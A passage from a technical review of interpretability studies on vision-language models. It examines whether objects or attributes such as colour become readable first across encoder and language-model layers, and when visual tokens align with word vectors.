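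The architecture does not force this order, because every patch can attend to every other from the first layer. Dorszewski and colleagues found a similar progression in ResNet50, a convolutional network whose early layers can combine only neighbouring pixels. Training seems to lead both kinds of network to build complex features out of simple ones.

However, these are counts of neurons, and a layer can encode colour accurately with a few neurons, or with a pattern across many that have no clear label individually. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the encoders to classify blood cells, a task in which colour and shape matter, the share of colour and texture neurons rose and the share of object neurons fell. The decline in colour neurons towards the output therefore depends partly on what the encoder was trained to do.

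Sparse autoencoders avoid some of the trouble with single neurons. These small networks rewrite a layer's vector as a combination of a few features from a long list, and the features are often easier to interpret than neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports hand annotations of 6,600 such features in CLIP, DINOv2 and an encoder trained on labelled photographs. Colours and lines were common in early layers and objects in late ones. The earliest features responded to patterns inside a single patch. One detected L-shaped corners but missed them when they spanned several patches. A feature in layer 5, counting from 0, detected the foreheads of many different animals.

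*VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports a similar progression in CLIP ViT-L, a closer comparison to LLaVA. Autoencoders trained on six layers between 2 and 22 learned features for colours and simple textures in the early layers, objects in the middle layers and whole scenes in the deepest layers.

*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) gives further support with a more direct measurement of colour. It measured how closely each layer of eleven encoders matched a graded, human-like organisation of colours. In the encoders trained with language, the match was already high at the input. It weakened towards the output in every encoder except the two MAE models, which are trained to reproduce pixels, a task that favours preserving colour to the end.

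### When the object supplies the colour

The colour in an image is available at earlier layers of an encoder than the object's name, but some colour information may come from recognising the object. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva tested this with pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with a typical colour, such as yellow for bananas. They turned the pictures grey, evened out the brightness and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the typical colour from ten options. They tested each probe on kinds of object absent from its training set, so it could not succeed by memorising that bananas are yellow.

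On grey pictures, the probe was right 40 to 44% of the time at its best layer in each of five encoders, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour. With the original colour pictures, its accuracy on CLIP was about 76%. In most of the encoders, accuracy on grey pictures improved from the early to the middle layers, roughly as object recognition did. In the later layers of four encoders, the predicted colour matched the typical colour of the object that a second probe identified about 55 to 65% of the time, even if that identification was wrong.

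When a patch of a banana decodes to "yellow" at layer 12 in LLaVA, the word could come from the pixels, from partial recognition of the banana, or from both. Li and colleagues used ordinary colour photographs, so their counts cannot separate these sources. This uncertainty is greater for "fur", since evidence that something is an animal also makes fur more likely.

### Does the encoder assemble objects?

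The order in which colours and objects appear across the layers is weak evidence that objects are assembled from attributes, because an encoder could detect fur early and recognise a bear late without grouping the bear's patches together. Li and colleagues' maps of object regions are also weak evidence of grouping. Their algorithm gives a patch with no recognised word the most common label among its neighbours, which smooths the regions and makes them look more like whole objects. When the researchers instead clustered the encoder's vectors by similarity, the clusters resembled the picture in shallow layers but became worse with depth.

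A more specific test is whether the vectors of two patches reveal that the patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe that takes two patch vectors, $x$ and $y$, and gives the probability that they do:

$$p(x,y) = \sigma\left(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\right)$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ pick out a few directions in which to compare the vectors, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. This lets the probe find grouping that an overall measure of similarity would miss. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" gives 72.6% accuracy. The probe's best accuracy was 90.2% in DINOv2-Large, 82.9% in CLIP and 76.3% in MAE. In CLIP, the best layer was at a relative depth of 0.65, close to where attribute words peak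 in LLaVA's encoder. In DINOv2-Large, the probe also did better than one that first classified each patch and then compared the classes, so the encoder represents more than the class of each patch. Li, Salehi and colleagues also found that removing this grouping information from the encoder worsened its performance on other tasks.

Later work shows that much of the grouping is local. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that the probe is less likely to link two patches of the same object the further apart they are, regardless of the object's size. The probe therefore groups the patches of large objects less reliably. A weaker part of the signal does not fade with distance, but it reflects the object's class, so the probe also tends to link separate objects of the same kind.

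This fits the principle of proximity better than the idea of a complete whole. The comparison with Gestalt psychology is also loose because the two-stage account starts from a collection of individual cues. In the Gestalt tradition, as *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) summarises it, people do not perceive a scene as such a collection. The evidence supports a gradual change from local features to object categories, together with partial grouping of patches, but no experiment here shows that CLIP must group a bear's patches before it can recognise the bear.

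### Why the language model may follow another order

All of this evidence concerns the vision encoder. Even the truncation method keeps the language-model layers the same and changes the number of encoder layers, so the curve shows how the encoder's output changes with depth.

In normal use, LLaVA's language model receives vectors that have already passed through almost the whole encoder and carry information about both fur and bears. The language model might make the object's name readable before its colour even if the encoder represents them in the opposite order. The logit-lens results that favour objects first come from the language model, so they do not contradict Li and colleagues.

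Probes inside the language model of Molmo, another VLM built on CLIP, give weak evidence that attributes come first. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva found that an object's typical colour was about as readable at the first layer as in the original CLIP encoder, while the object's identity became more readable over later layers. But identifying one of 708 objects is harder than choosing one of ten colours, so the difference may come from the tests.

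## The case that the order differs from model to model

If objects appear in earlier layers than attributes in some experiments and in later layers in others, there may be no general order. On this view, the order depends on the model's architecture, its training and the particular attribute.

Two models can represent objects and attributes at different layers but in the same order. Suppose one model's object profile passes the threshold at layer 5 and its colour profile at layer 10, while another model's profiles pass it at layers 15 and 20. Objects come first in both models, and the order would differ only if colour came first in one of them. Most of the evidence for the view that order varies between models concerns layers, and only a little concerns order.

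### Ranking a word against its competitors

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) studied why VLMs give wrong answers about an object's colour, material or shape. It tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,074 images from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a set of crowded photographs with objects outlined and labelled by attribute. Each question came with a fixed list of 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes to choose from.

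Their probe, VELens, starts from the logit lens. Instead of taking the highest-scoring word, it checks how the right word ranks against its competitors. At layer $\ell$, the score for visual token $i$ is

$$s_\ell(i) = \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u \in T^-} \mathbf{1}\{\text{rank}_\ell(i,u) > r_\ell(i)\}$$

where $T^-$ is the set of competing words, $\text{rank}_\ell(i,u)$ is the place of word $u$ in the lens's ranking, and $r_\ell(i)$ is the best place that any spelling of the right word reaches. The score is the share of competitors that rank below the right word.

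For a visual token from a yellow car, the probe might compare the rank of "yellow" with the ranks of only "red" and "blue". If "yellow" ranks 40th, "red" 900th and "blue" 25th, the token scores 1/2, because "yellow" ranks above only "red". If "yellow" rises to third in a later layer, above "blue", the score becomes 1. The token would also score 1 with "yellow" in 9,000th place if the other two ranked lower still, so the probe can detect colour information long before a colour word tops the ranking. An object's name is compared with the entire rest of the vocabulary.

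VELens averages the attribute scores over the tokens in the object's region, and takes the median for object names. A logistic regression then combines the results from all layers into a yes-or-no answer. It learns attributes from values that the dataset marks as present or absent, and objects by distinguishing the object's region from the rest of the picture. This avoids a weakness of the word counts by Li and colleagues, in which a patch could count as "fur" or "bear" but not both.

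Veikherman and colleagues measured accuracy as ROC-AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). It reached 0.97 in LLaVA and 0.94 in Qwen for both colour and material, 0.91 and 0.87 for shape, and 0.90 and 0.81 for objects. Shape was the hardest attribute in both models. The researchers suggest that a small patch of a red wooden table is enough to reveal its colour and material, but not whether the table is round.

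### Different curves in LLaVA and Qwen

To draw layer profiles, Veikherman and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each layer's score. Accuracy generally improved towards the upper layers in both Qwen and LLaVA, but the curves had different shapes. In Qwen, material was already easy to read in the early layers, while accuracy for colour and object names rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA, accuracy for object names rose more gradually. They conclude that there is no universal layer at which visual information becomes accessible.

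The curves for Qwen also suggest that attributes don't form a single stage. In this model, an experiment on materials would show attributes rising before objects, but an experiment on colours would show attributes and objects rising at about the same depth.

However, the object and attribute curves are hard to compare with each other. An attribute word is compared with at most 14 other values, while an object's name is compared with the whole vocabulary. The classifier's task also differs, since for attributes it must tell a true value from a false one for the same region, and for objects it must tell one region from another. Comparing the same curve across two models is safer, although the logit lens may suit the early layers of one model better than those of the other. The vision encoder has already processed colour, so Qwen's late rise is probably a change in how well the vectors match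 colour words.

A bias could also inflate the early result for material. An early layer might rank "wood" above "foam" whatever the picture shows. If wood is more often the true answer in the data, the probe would gain accuracy without using the image. Testing the probe on mismatched pictures would show how much of the early accuracy comes from this bias.

In LLaVA, the order varied from object to object. The researchers took five random visual tokens from each of three objects and listed the top-ranked word at every layer. For a hat and a bowl, "hat" and "bowl" ranked first in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" followed. The tokens from a plate gave nothing informative until the middle layers, where "plate", "white" and "round" all appeared. These three examples don't show how common such differences are, and "red" may have ranked second behind "hat" from the start. But if the differences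 are common, an average order could be a poor guide to any particular picture.

### Wrong answers despite readable information

Veikherman and colleagues built the probe mainly to separate two causes of error. A model may fail to encode that a traffic light is red, or it may encode this and still answer "green". They attributed an error to the second cause if the probe detected both the object and its correct attribute, which it did for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

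Because the probe makes mistakes, the researchers also calculated bounds on the true share, $\mu$. For the lower bound, they added noise to the object, enough to weaken the visual signal but not enough to change the right answer. Let $N$ be the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing on the original image, and $N_{\text{noisy}}$ the share in which it finds nothing on the noisy one. They assume that when the information is truly missing, the probe finds nothing at least as often as it does on noisy images. Errors with missing information then contribute at least $(1-\mu)N_{\text{noisy}}$ to $N$, which gives

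$$\mu \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{N}{N_{\text{noisy}}}$$

For example, if the probe finds nothing in 15% of errors, and in 60% of them after the noise, then at most a quarter (15/60) of the errors can lack the information, so at least 75% must contain it. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

The upper bound comes from the opposite test, in which everything except the object is blurred. If $D$ is the share of errors in which the probe detects the information, and $D_{\text{clear}}$ is the share after blurring, then $\mu \leq D/D_{\text{clear}}$. Blurring raised detection in LLaVA by only about two percentage points, so this bound is close to 100% and rules out very little.

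The lower bound depends on the assumption about noise, which could be wrong. Noisy regions may produce vectors unlike any in the probe's training data. The probe could then fail to detect information more often than it would on a clean image that lacked it, and the bound would be too high.

An intervention gives some independent support. At every layer, the researchers multiplied the attention weights from the question's tokens to the object's region by about seven, then renormalised. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected the information and 12% of the other errors. It also made about 5% of the correct answers wrong. The difference between the two correction rates is in the expected direction, but most errors of both kinds remained.

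The study doesn't cover relations. Veikherman and colleagues note that detecting a cat and a dog separately doesn't show that the cat is left of the dog.

### Separate axes for objects and positions

*Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) also found different layer profiles in different models, using a method that does not use the vocabulary. It applied independent component analysis (ICA) to the visual tokens of Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. ICA looks for axes in a layer's vectors such that a token's value on one axis reveals as little as possible about its values on the others. It needs no labels and can find properties that no single word describes, such as a place in the picture.

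The study gave each model 740 photographs without any text, ten for each of 74 object categories, and computed 740 axes at every layer. It then took the 100 visual tokens with the highest values on each axis. An axis counted as object-selective if most of these tokens showed the same category, and as position-selective if the standard deviation of their relative coordinates was smaller than the region that one token covers. In Qwen, the top tokens on one axis showed zebras, and those on another came from the upper left of the picture. On other axes, they showed black regions on different kinds of object, but for colour the study gives only examples, not a curve across layers.

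| | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the language model | 36 | 32 | 34 |
| Visual tokens per image | 265 on average | 576 | 256 |
| Attention among visual tokens | earlier tokens only | earlier tokens only | both directions |
| Object-selective axes | common early, then few | common early, fewer in the middle, more again late | common early, fewer in the middle, more again late |
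| Position-selective axes | increase with depth | fewer, fairly stable | fewer, fairly stable |

The trends in Qwen stayed similar when Kitano and colleagues changed the number of axes to 74 or 265, and when they repeated the 74-axis analysis with different random starting points. They did not run these checks on the other two models.

A fall in object-selective axes need not mean that a layer has lost information about objects. Imagine a layer with three axes, each of which responds to two kinds of animal:

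| | Axis A | Axis B | Axis C | A + C − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Giraffe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The top tokens on each axis would be an even mix of two animals, so no axis would count as selective. Yet a linear probe could identify zebras perfectly by computing A + C − B. ICA is designed to undo such mixtures, but it optimizes for statistical independence, not animal categories, so it may fail. Every layer also has the same number of axes, so if more of them encode position in Qwen's deeper layers, fewer are left for objects.

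The two studies report different results for objects in Qwen models. With VELens, object names become much more readable near the end of Qwen2.5-VL, whereas object-selective axes are rare in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL. The models belong to different generations, which may explain some of the difference. The results are also compatible, because a vector can match the word "zebra" well without any single axis being selective for zebras, so a difference between two published layer profiles may come from the method as well as the model.

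### Which layers control what a model writes

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used an intervention called activation steering to compare four kinds of visual concept in six models. To obtain a vector for "cat", they collected 100 pairs of images with and without the concept, and averaged the difference between the vectors at the last token:

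$$v^{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\ell}(x_n^{+}) - h^{\ell}(x_n^{-})\right)$$

They then added $v^{\ell}$ to layer $\ell$ while the model described a different picture. In one example, adding the vector for "fish" made a model report a fish in a glass of water on a table of fruit.

For each test case, the researchers recorded the layer at which steering brought the description closest in meaning to the concept. They also used GPT-4o to judge whether the concept appeared in the text, and calculated a success rate for each layer from those judgments. An evenness index, defined as one minus the Gini coefficient, measures how evenly success is spread across layers. It is near 0 if only a few layers work and 1 if all work equally well.

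| Kind of concept | Example | Best layers in Gemma 3 | Success rate at the best layer, mean of six models | Evenness across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | cat | two peaks, at layers 19 and 33 | 0.587 | 0.071 |
| Visual style | cartoon | spread widely | 0.257 | 0.338 |
| Emotion | sadness | middle | 0.754 | 0.341 |
| Abstract concept | justice | late | 0.253 | 0.429 |

The best layers were similar in the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 but differed between model families. Deng and colleagues attribute this to architecture and training, which models of one family largely share. However, models of the same family can also differ considerably. The evenness index for emotions differed more between Qwen3-VL-8B (0.525) and Qwen3-VL-32B (0.272) than between Gemma3-4B (0.306) and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B (0.394), which belong to different families.

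This experiment shows where a concept can be pushed into the answer, which may not be where the model encodes it when processing the image. The vectors came from the last token, not from visual tokens. The instruction was also "Describe the image concisely" for entities but "Describe the emotional atmosphere of the image" for emotions, so some of the difference between the four rows may come from the instruction.

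The spread across layers also depends on how the effect of steering is measured. When measured by how strongly the model internally favoured the target word, the effect was spread almost evenly over the layers for all four kinds, with average indices between 0.90 and 0.97. The effect for entities was concentrated in a few layers only when measured by the text the model wrote. The study includes no relations and no attributes of single objects, since a style or a mood belongs to the whole picture. It is relevant here mainly because the most effective layers depended on both the concept and the model.

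### Which design choices could cause the differences

Qwen, LLaVA and Gemma differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot identify a cause. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, ran a more controlled test of attention among visual tokens. They trained six VLMs with the same recipe and the same language model, Vicuna-7B. Each VLM combined one of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2) with one of two attention rules. Visual tokens could attend either to all other visual tokens or only to earlier ones.

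At each layer, linear probes assigned every visual token to one of 150 classes, such as wall or bed. The researchers scored the resulting maps by mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. With SigLIP and attention to earlier tokens only, the score peaked at 35.39 at layer 12 and then declined. With attention in both directions, it kept rising to 41.26 at layer 32, so this one design change moved the peak 20 layers later.

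The same change raised the best score by only 0.42 points with CLIP and 0.32 with DINOv2. Most of the CLIP model's gain was at the start of the image. Accuracy rose by 14.35 percentage points at the first patch, which could not draw on any other patch before the change. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) recommends attention in both directions because image regions have no natural order in time. There was only one model for each combination, so chance differences in training may explain some of the SigLIP result. The direction of attention also can't fully explain the ICA profiles, since LLaVA and Gemma have similar profiles but different attention rules.

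Position encoding is a more plausible reason for Qwen's many position-selective axes. Transformers commonly rotate the vectors that attention compares, by angles that depend on each token's position. The attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ then depends on the offset between them:

$$s_{ij} = q_i^{\top} R(p_j - p_i)\, k_j$$

If $p$ is a place in the sequence, a patch in a 24 by 24 grid is one step from its right-hand neighbour but 24 steps from the patch below it. Since Qwen2-VL, the Qwen models have instead used separate coordinates for time, height and width. According to Qwen Team, Qwen3-VL alternates these coordinates across the fast and slow rotations, mainly to help with long videos.

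In *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of these coordinates on attention among patches from their effects on attention between text and patches. With one shared set of coordinates, a text token can be at the same offset from every patch only if all the patches have the same position. They therefore gave each kind of attention its own coordinates. Grid coordinates helped models locate fine details when used among patches, but added little between text and patches and sometimes made performance worse there. This fits the idea that Qwen's coordinates help it preserve the layout of the picture, but the experiment measured task performance, not layer profiles.

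The encoder features that Qwen3-VL adds in its first three language-model layers can't directly explain a rise in position-selective axes many layers later. Models that add such features also use them differently. In the recolouring test by Du and colleagues, Qwen3-VL and the original DeepStack gave opposite results, and Granite Vision, another model of this type, fell in between. Recolouring an object changed Granite Vision's answers about that object more than its answers about an untouched one, with a difference of 18 percentage points at the input and 27 at the later layers. The extra features also differ in content, since DeepStack supplies sharper crops of the picture and Qwen3-VL supplies output from the middle of its encoder.

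The effect of training is harder to isolate. The Qwen Team trained only the connectors on about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on roughly 2.1 trillion more, while LLaVA-1.5 learned from 558,000 captioned images and 665,000 instruction examples. Kitano and colleagues suggest that long multimodal training may teach a language model computations specific to visual tokens. However, none of these studies varies the amount of training while keeping the design fixed. The choice of language model is another possible cause of the different orders.

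### Whether a common tendency remains

Models can differ from one another and still share a general tendency, and several of these results show a common pattern. With VELens, most information became more readable towards the upper layers in both models. With all three encoders that Wu and colleagues tested, the segmentation score fell at the connector and then recovered in the language model, though the recovery was weaker with DINOv2. Krojer and colleagues found a shared pattern across six VLMs in how visual tokens align with the language model's layers.

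In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied which layer of the vision encoder supplied the visual tokens in two VLMs, on seven tasks each. The best layer seemed to vary, but only within the last fifth of the encoder. It was always between 23 and 27 in the 27-layer encoder, and between 20 and 23 in the 24-layer one. The default layer, the second to last, was best in only one of the 14 cases. But the other layers beat it by at most about three percentage points, and when researchers try many layers on the same questions, one of them is likely to beat the default by chance.

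The case for a common order is strongest in vision encoders, where Dorszewski and colleagues found colours before objects in four differently trained models. Inside the language model, the shared patterns are in how readable information becomes with depth, not in whether objects or attributes come first. Two or three models per study are too few to estimate an average order. A better test would apply the same probes to dozens of models, including pairs that differ in only one design choice, and count how often each property comes first.

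## How early visual tokens align with words

Whether the language model represents objects first depends partly on when an object's visual tokens begin to match its name. Studies from 2024 and 2025 placed this match about 60 to 80% of the way through the language model. In 2026, three groups found matches at the input or just after it. The studies compared visual tokens with different kinds of word vectors, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

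### The evidence for late alignment

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, began by locating an object's information in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They took photographs from COCO, a large collection with outlined and labelled objects. They kept those with a small object that the model could identify normally, but not after they had covered it with noise. This excluded objects that the model could guess from the rest of the scene. They then replaced selected visual tokens, before the first layer of the language model, with the average visual token from 50,000 other images. The table shows what share of correct answers became wrong:

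| Visual tokens replaced | Average number | Describing the image | "Is there a …?" | Open question about the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object's own and all adjacent ones | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Those rated most important by a gradient method | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random ones | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Information about an object is therefore concentrated near the object's position in the image when it enters the language model. The adjacent tokens matter too, probably because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. The filtered collection had 4,318 images, but every LLaVA percentage in the first two tests is a multiple of 1/39 or 1/41, so these figures probably come from only about 40 images. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, had even larger drops for the object and its adjacent tokens (83%, 86% and 96%), apparently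 on several hundred images.

In a separate test of whether the tokens resemble the object's name, Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to 170 photographs with larger objects. At the best layer for each photograph, the object's name was the top word for an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens. That layer was 25.7 on average, out of 33 counting the input. In Qwen2-VL-2B the match was weaker, at 6.5%, and the best layer was 25.1 out of 29, although a few tokens matched in the early layers too. These percentages leave out words that describe the object well without naming it. Tokens from a patterned sweater, for example, gave "cross" and the beginning of "diamond", which fit the pattern.

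The model also seems to use an object's tokens fairly late. On 100 open questions, Neo and colleagues blocked the last position's attention to the object's tokens and their neighbours. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 had no effect, while blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of normal. The tokens may become useful only when they resemble words, but the last position may also need the earlier layers to process the question before it can attend to the right object.

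Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar boundary in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, which studies why VLMs mention objects that are not in the picture. In a single illustrated example, they applied the logit lens to three regions of a photograph in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The top words had little to do with the image patches in layers 5 to 18 but matched them in layers 19 to 26. Across 4,397 correctly named objects in descriptions of 2,000 images, attention also contributed more to the correct word in layers 19 to 26 than in layers 5 to 18. They measured this contribution with the logit lens too, so it is not independent support.

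The best evidence for late alignment came from a method that doesn't use output words. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built a VLM whose language model could not adapt to images. They joined CLIP's encoder to Gemma-2-2B through a single linear layer and trained only that layer. Because the language model stayed the same, they could use sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on its text vectors. Each feature in these autoencoders came with a short verbal description. At each layer, Venhoff and colleagues measured how badly the autoencoder reconstructed the $N$ visual tokens:

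$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert h_i^{\ell} - \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(h_i^{\ell})\right\rVert_2^2$$

A low error means features learned from text are enough to describe the visual tokens. Venhoff and colleagues also measured how many features each token activated, and asked GPT-4o whether the descriptions of the three strongest features in an image matched anything in it. The error and the number of active features fell with depth, while the matches increased steeply in the middle-to-late layers. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. The researchers concluded that visual tokens are misaligned with the language model's features before that layer.

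### Why the logit lens favours late layers

Training fits the unembedding matrix only to vectors from the last layer, so if an earlier layer encodes "cup" in a different direction, the logit lens misses it. Venhoff and colleagues therefore argue that the lens can miss information in the layers where images and text begin to combine. Looking only at the top word makes the test even stricter. Veikherman and colleagues reduced this problem by ranking the right word against competing words.

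Another problem is that the matrix is used to predict the next word, which may differ from the word that describes the current position. Krojer and colleagues showed this with pictures of printed text. For a visual token covering the printed word "couch", the logit lens gave "potato", a plausible next word. The token could still encode "couch" even though the logit lens gave a different word.

The Tuned Lens is meant to fix the first problem by adding a trained linear correction to each layer's vector before applying the unembedding matrix. Krojer and colleagues trained such corrections on the visual tokens of four models and measured the share of tokens that could then be decoded into a word related to the image. The share rose from 7.1 to 8.9% in one model and fell in the other three. In a model that combined the language model OLMo-7B with CLIP's encoder, the corrections helped in the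 early layers but hurt badly in the late ones, so the average dropped from 34.3 to 25.2%. This may be because the corrections are trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, which is still a next word.

Measurements by Jiang and colleagues also suggest that the model draws on an object's tokens before the logit lens finds fitting words. When LLaVA generated an object's name, its attention to the image was already high in layers 5 to 18. This attention was higher for real objects than for invented ones, and its total over these layers distinguished the two with a ROC-AUC of 0.74, better than an existing method based on the logit lens. High attention doesn't prove that information about the object moved in those layers, but it would be odd for it to predict errors so well if the visual tokens contributed nothing until layer 19.

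### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

Krojer and colleagues developed LatentLens to compare visual tokens with words as they appear inside the language model. They ran about three million short descriptions from Visual Genome through the language model and stored the vectors of individual words at eight layers. For a visual token with vector $h_i^{\ell'}$ at layer $\ell'$, they computed its cosine similarity to each stored vector $r_{j,t}^{\ell}$, which belongs to word $t$ of description $j$ at layer $\ell$:

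$$s = \frac{h_i^{\ell'} \cdot r_{j,t}^{\ell}}{\lVert h_i^{\ell'}\rVert \, \lVert r_{j,t}^{\ell}\rVert}$$

The two layers can differ, so a visual token at the input can match a word from layer 8. Each match gives a word together with its context. For example, a token from a church tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The researchers checked 50 successful matches and found that the context improved the description in 64% of them and was misleading in 8%.

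To score the method, the researchers gave GPT-5 the five closest words, without their contexts, and the image with a box around the token's region and its immediate surroundings. GPT-5 counted a token as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the box, described a related idea or named something elsewhere in the image. The researchers checked 1,020 of these judgements and agreed with 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

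Averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers tested, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% for the nearest input embeddings and 24% for the logit lens. An input embedding is the fixed vector with which a word enters the language model. In the nine VLMs for which Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector, 60 to 85% of tokens were interpretable with LatentLens at almost every layer, including the input. With the logit lens, less than 25% were interpretable in the early layers of the same models, and 60 to 80% in the late layers of those built on OLMo.

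The 68% figure can include tokens that do not match the name of their object. About 65% of the related words named something visible in the token's region, 19% described a related idea, and 16% named something elsewhere in the image, so a patch of sky could count as interpretable because one of its closest words was "trees". The criterion is still strict enough to detect learning. In one model, only 11.7% of tokens passed after 100 of the 12,000 training steps, and more than 70% passed at the end.

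The alignment also depends on the task used to train the connector. Replacing the three-layer connector with a single linear layer made almost no difference. But when the researchers trained a connector only to help answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, the share of interpretable visual tokens fell by 34 percentage points. The words that still matched were general ones such as "upper" and "background". Training on captions thus seems to produce the resemblance to words, even when the language model is frozen.

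Some off-the-shelf models scored much lower at first. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B averaged 33 to 35%, and Qwen2-VL-7B dropped sharply at some layers. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced these drops to a few text vectors that were the closest match for most visual tokens regardless of the image. After they standardised each dimension of the vectors, about 50 to 80% of tokens were interpretable at each layer in all three models.

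LatentLens does not show whether the model uses these resemblances. A token can be close to a relevant word without helping the model describe the picture well. VLMs with a DINOv2 encoder, which was trained without text, had visual tokens about as interpretable as those of VLMs with CLIP or SigLIP, both trained on image-text pairs. But the DINOv2 models' captions scored 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for the others.

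### Why input tokens resemble text from the middle layers

At the input of a language model, the word "stories" has the same vector whether it means tales or the floors of a building. The model needs several layers to determine the word's meaning from the surrounding words. By the time a visual token from a tall building enters the language model, the vision encoder has already combined it with information from the rest of the picture. The token may therefore be closer to the layer 8 vector for "stories" in "building with many stories" than to the word's layer 0 vector.

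Krojer and colleagues found this pattern in all 15 models and call it the Mid-Layer Leap. In OLMo-7B with SigLIP, most of the closest matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8 of the language model. In Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token was from. When the language model was frozen, visual tokens also changed little as they passed through it. Their cosine similarity to their input vectors often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

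Part of the reason is that visual tokens are long vectors. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, they were often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens. A layer that adds a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a text token of length 10 by 45 degrees, but a visual token of length 1,000 by only about half a degree. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* by shrinking the visual tokens to a hundredth of their length before they entered the language model. The early layers then changed them much as they change text, but the model understood images less well. This suggests that the model relies on visual tokens passing through the early layers nearly intact, although it may also have done worse because it had never trained on such short tokens.

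If the early layers add little, visual tokens should be able to skip them. Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that visual tokens entered at a later layer. Averaged over several groups of tests, the normal model scored 52.7, the model with entry at layer 5 scored 53.3, and the model with entry at layer 10 scored 51.3. The first few layers therefore seem unnecessary for visual tokens, at least when the model is trained with those tokens skipping them.

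This could explain the late alignment that Venhoff and colleagues found. They compared visual tokens at each layer with features of text from the same layer. A visual token that enters the model resembling text from the middle layers will match poorly at layer 2, even if it encodes the object clearly. Their error measure also doesn't correct for vector length. A vector ten times as long gives an error a hundred times as large for the same relative mismatch, so part of the high early error may come from long visual tokens. Venhoff and colleagues themselves suggest that the encoder's output fits the middle-to-late layers better than the early ones.

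A poor match with input embeddings is also weak evidence against early alignment. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* reports that, in a LLaVA-style model built on Qwen2.5-3B, the input embeddings closest to visual tokens were often those of strings such as "_status", with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. At the output, some of the same tokens gave fitting words such as "tail" and "helmets". The paper concludes that the language model gradually translates visual tokens into text. But the match with input embeddings depends a good deal on the language model. Krojer and colleagues found that less than 20% of visual tokens matched a relevant input embedding in models built on Qwen2, while 34 to 62% did so from the input onward in models built on OLMo. The difference between these models was small when visual tokens were compared with words in context instead.

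Some recent work still supports gradual convergence. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) projected image and text vectors onto three dimensions that capture much of their variation. In the model whose visual tokens enter at the input, the image and text vectors formed separate groups that merged by the final layers. This result describes the overall distance between images and text. Even when the two groups are far apart, "cup" can have the same position within the text group as pictures of cups have within the image group. Subtracting each group's average would then reveal the match.

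The language model still processes visual tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model did learn from images, the tokens' similarity to their input vectors fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the layers. Preventing visual tokens from attending to one another can also hurt performance. When Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B in this way, its score on general questions stayed at 58.7, but its score for finding the object that a phrase describes fell from 54.0 to 37.2. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* reports a larger loss on general questions in a model built on Qwen2.5-3B (from 65.9 to 50.2) than in one built on the 7-billion-parameter version (from 68.5 to 67.0). An early match with words may be enough to name an object, while other tasks still depend on how later layers process its tokens.

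### Images made from word vectors

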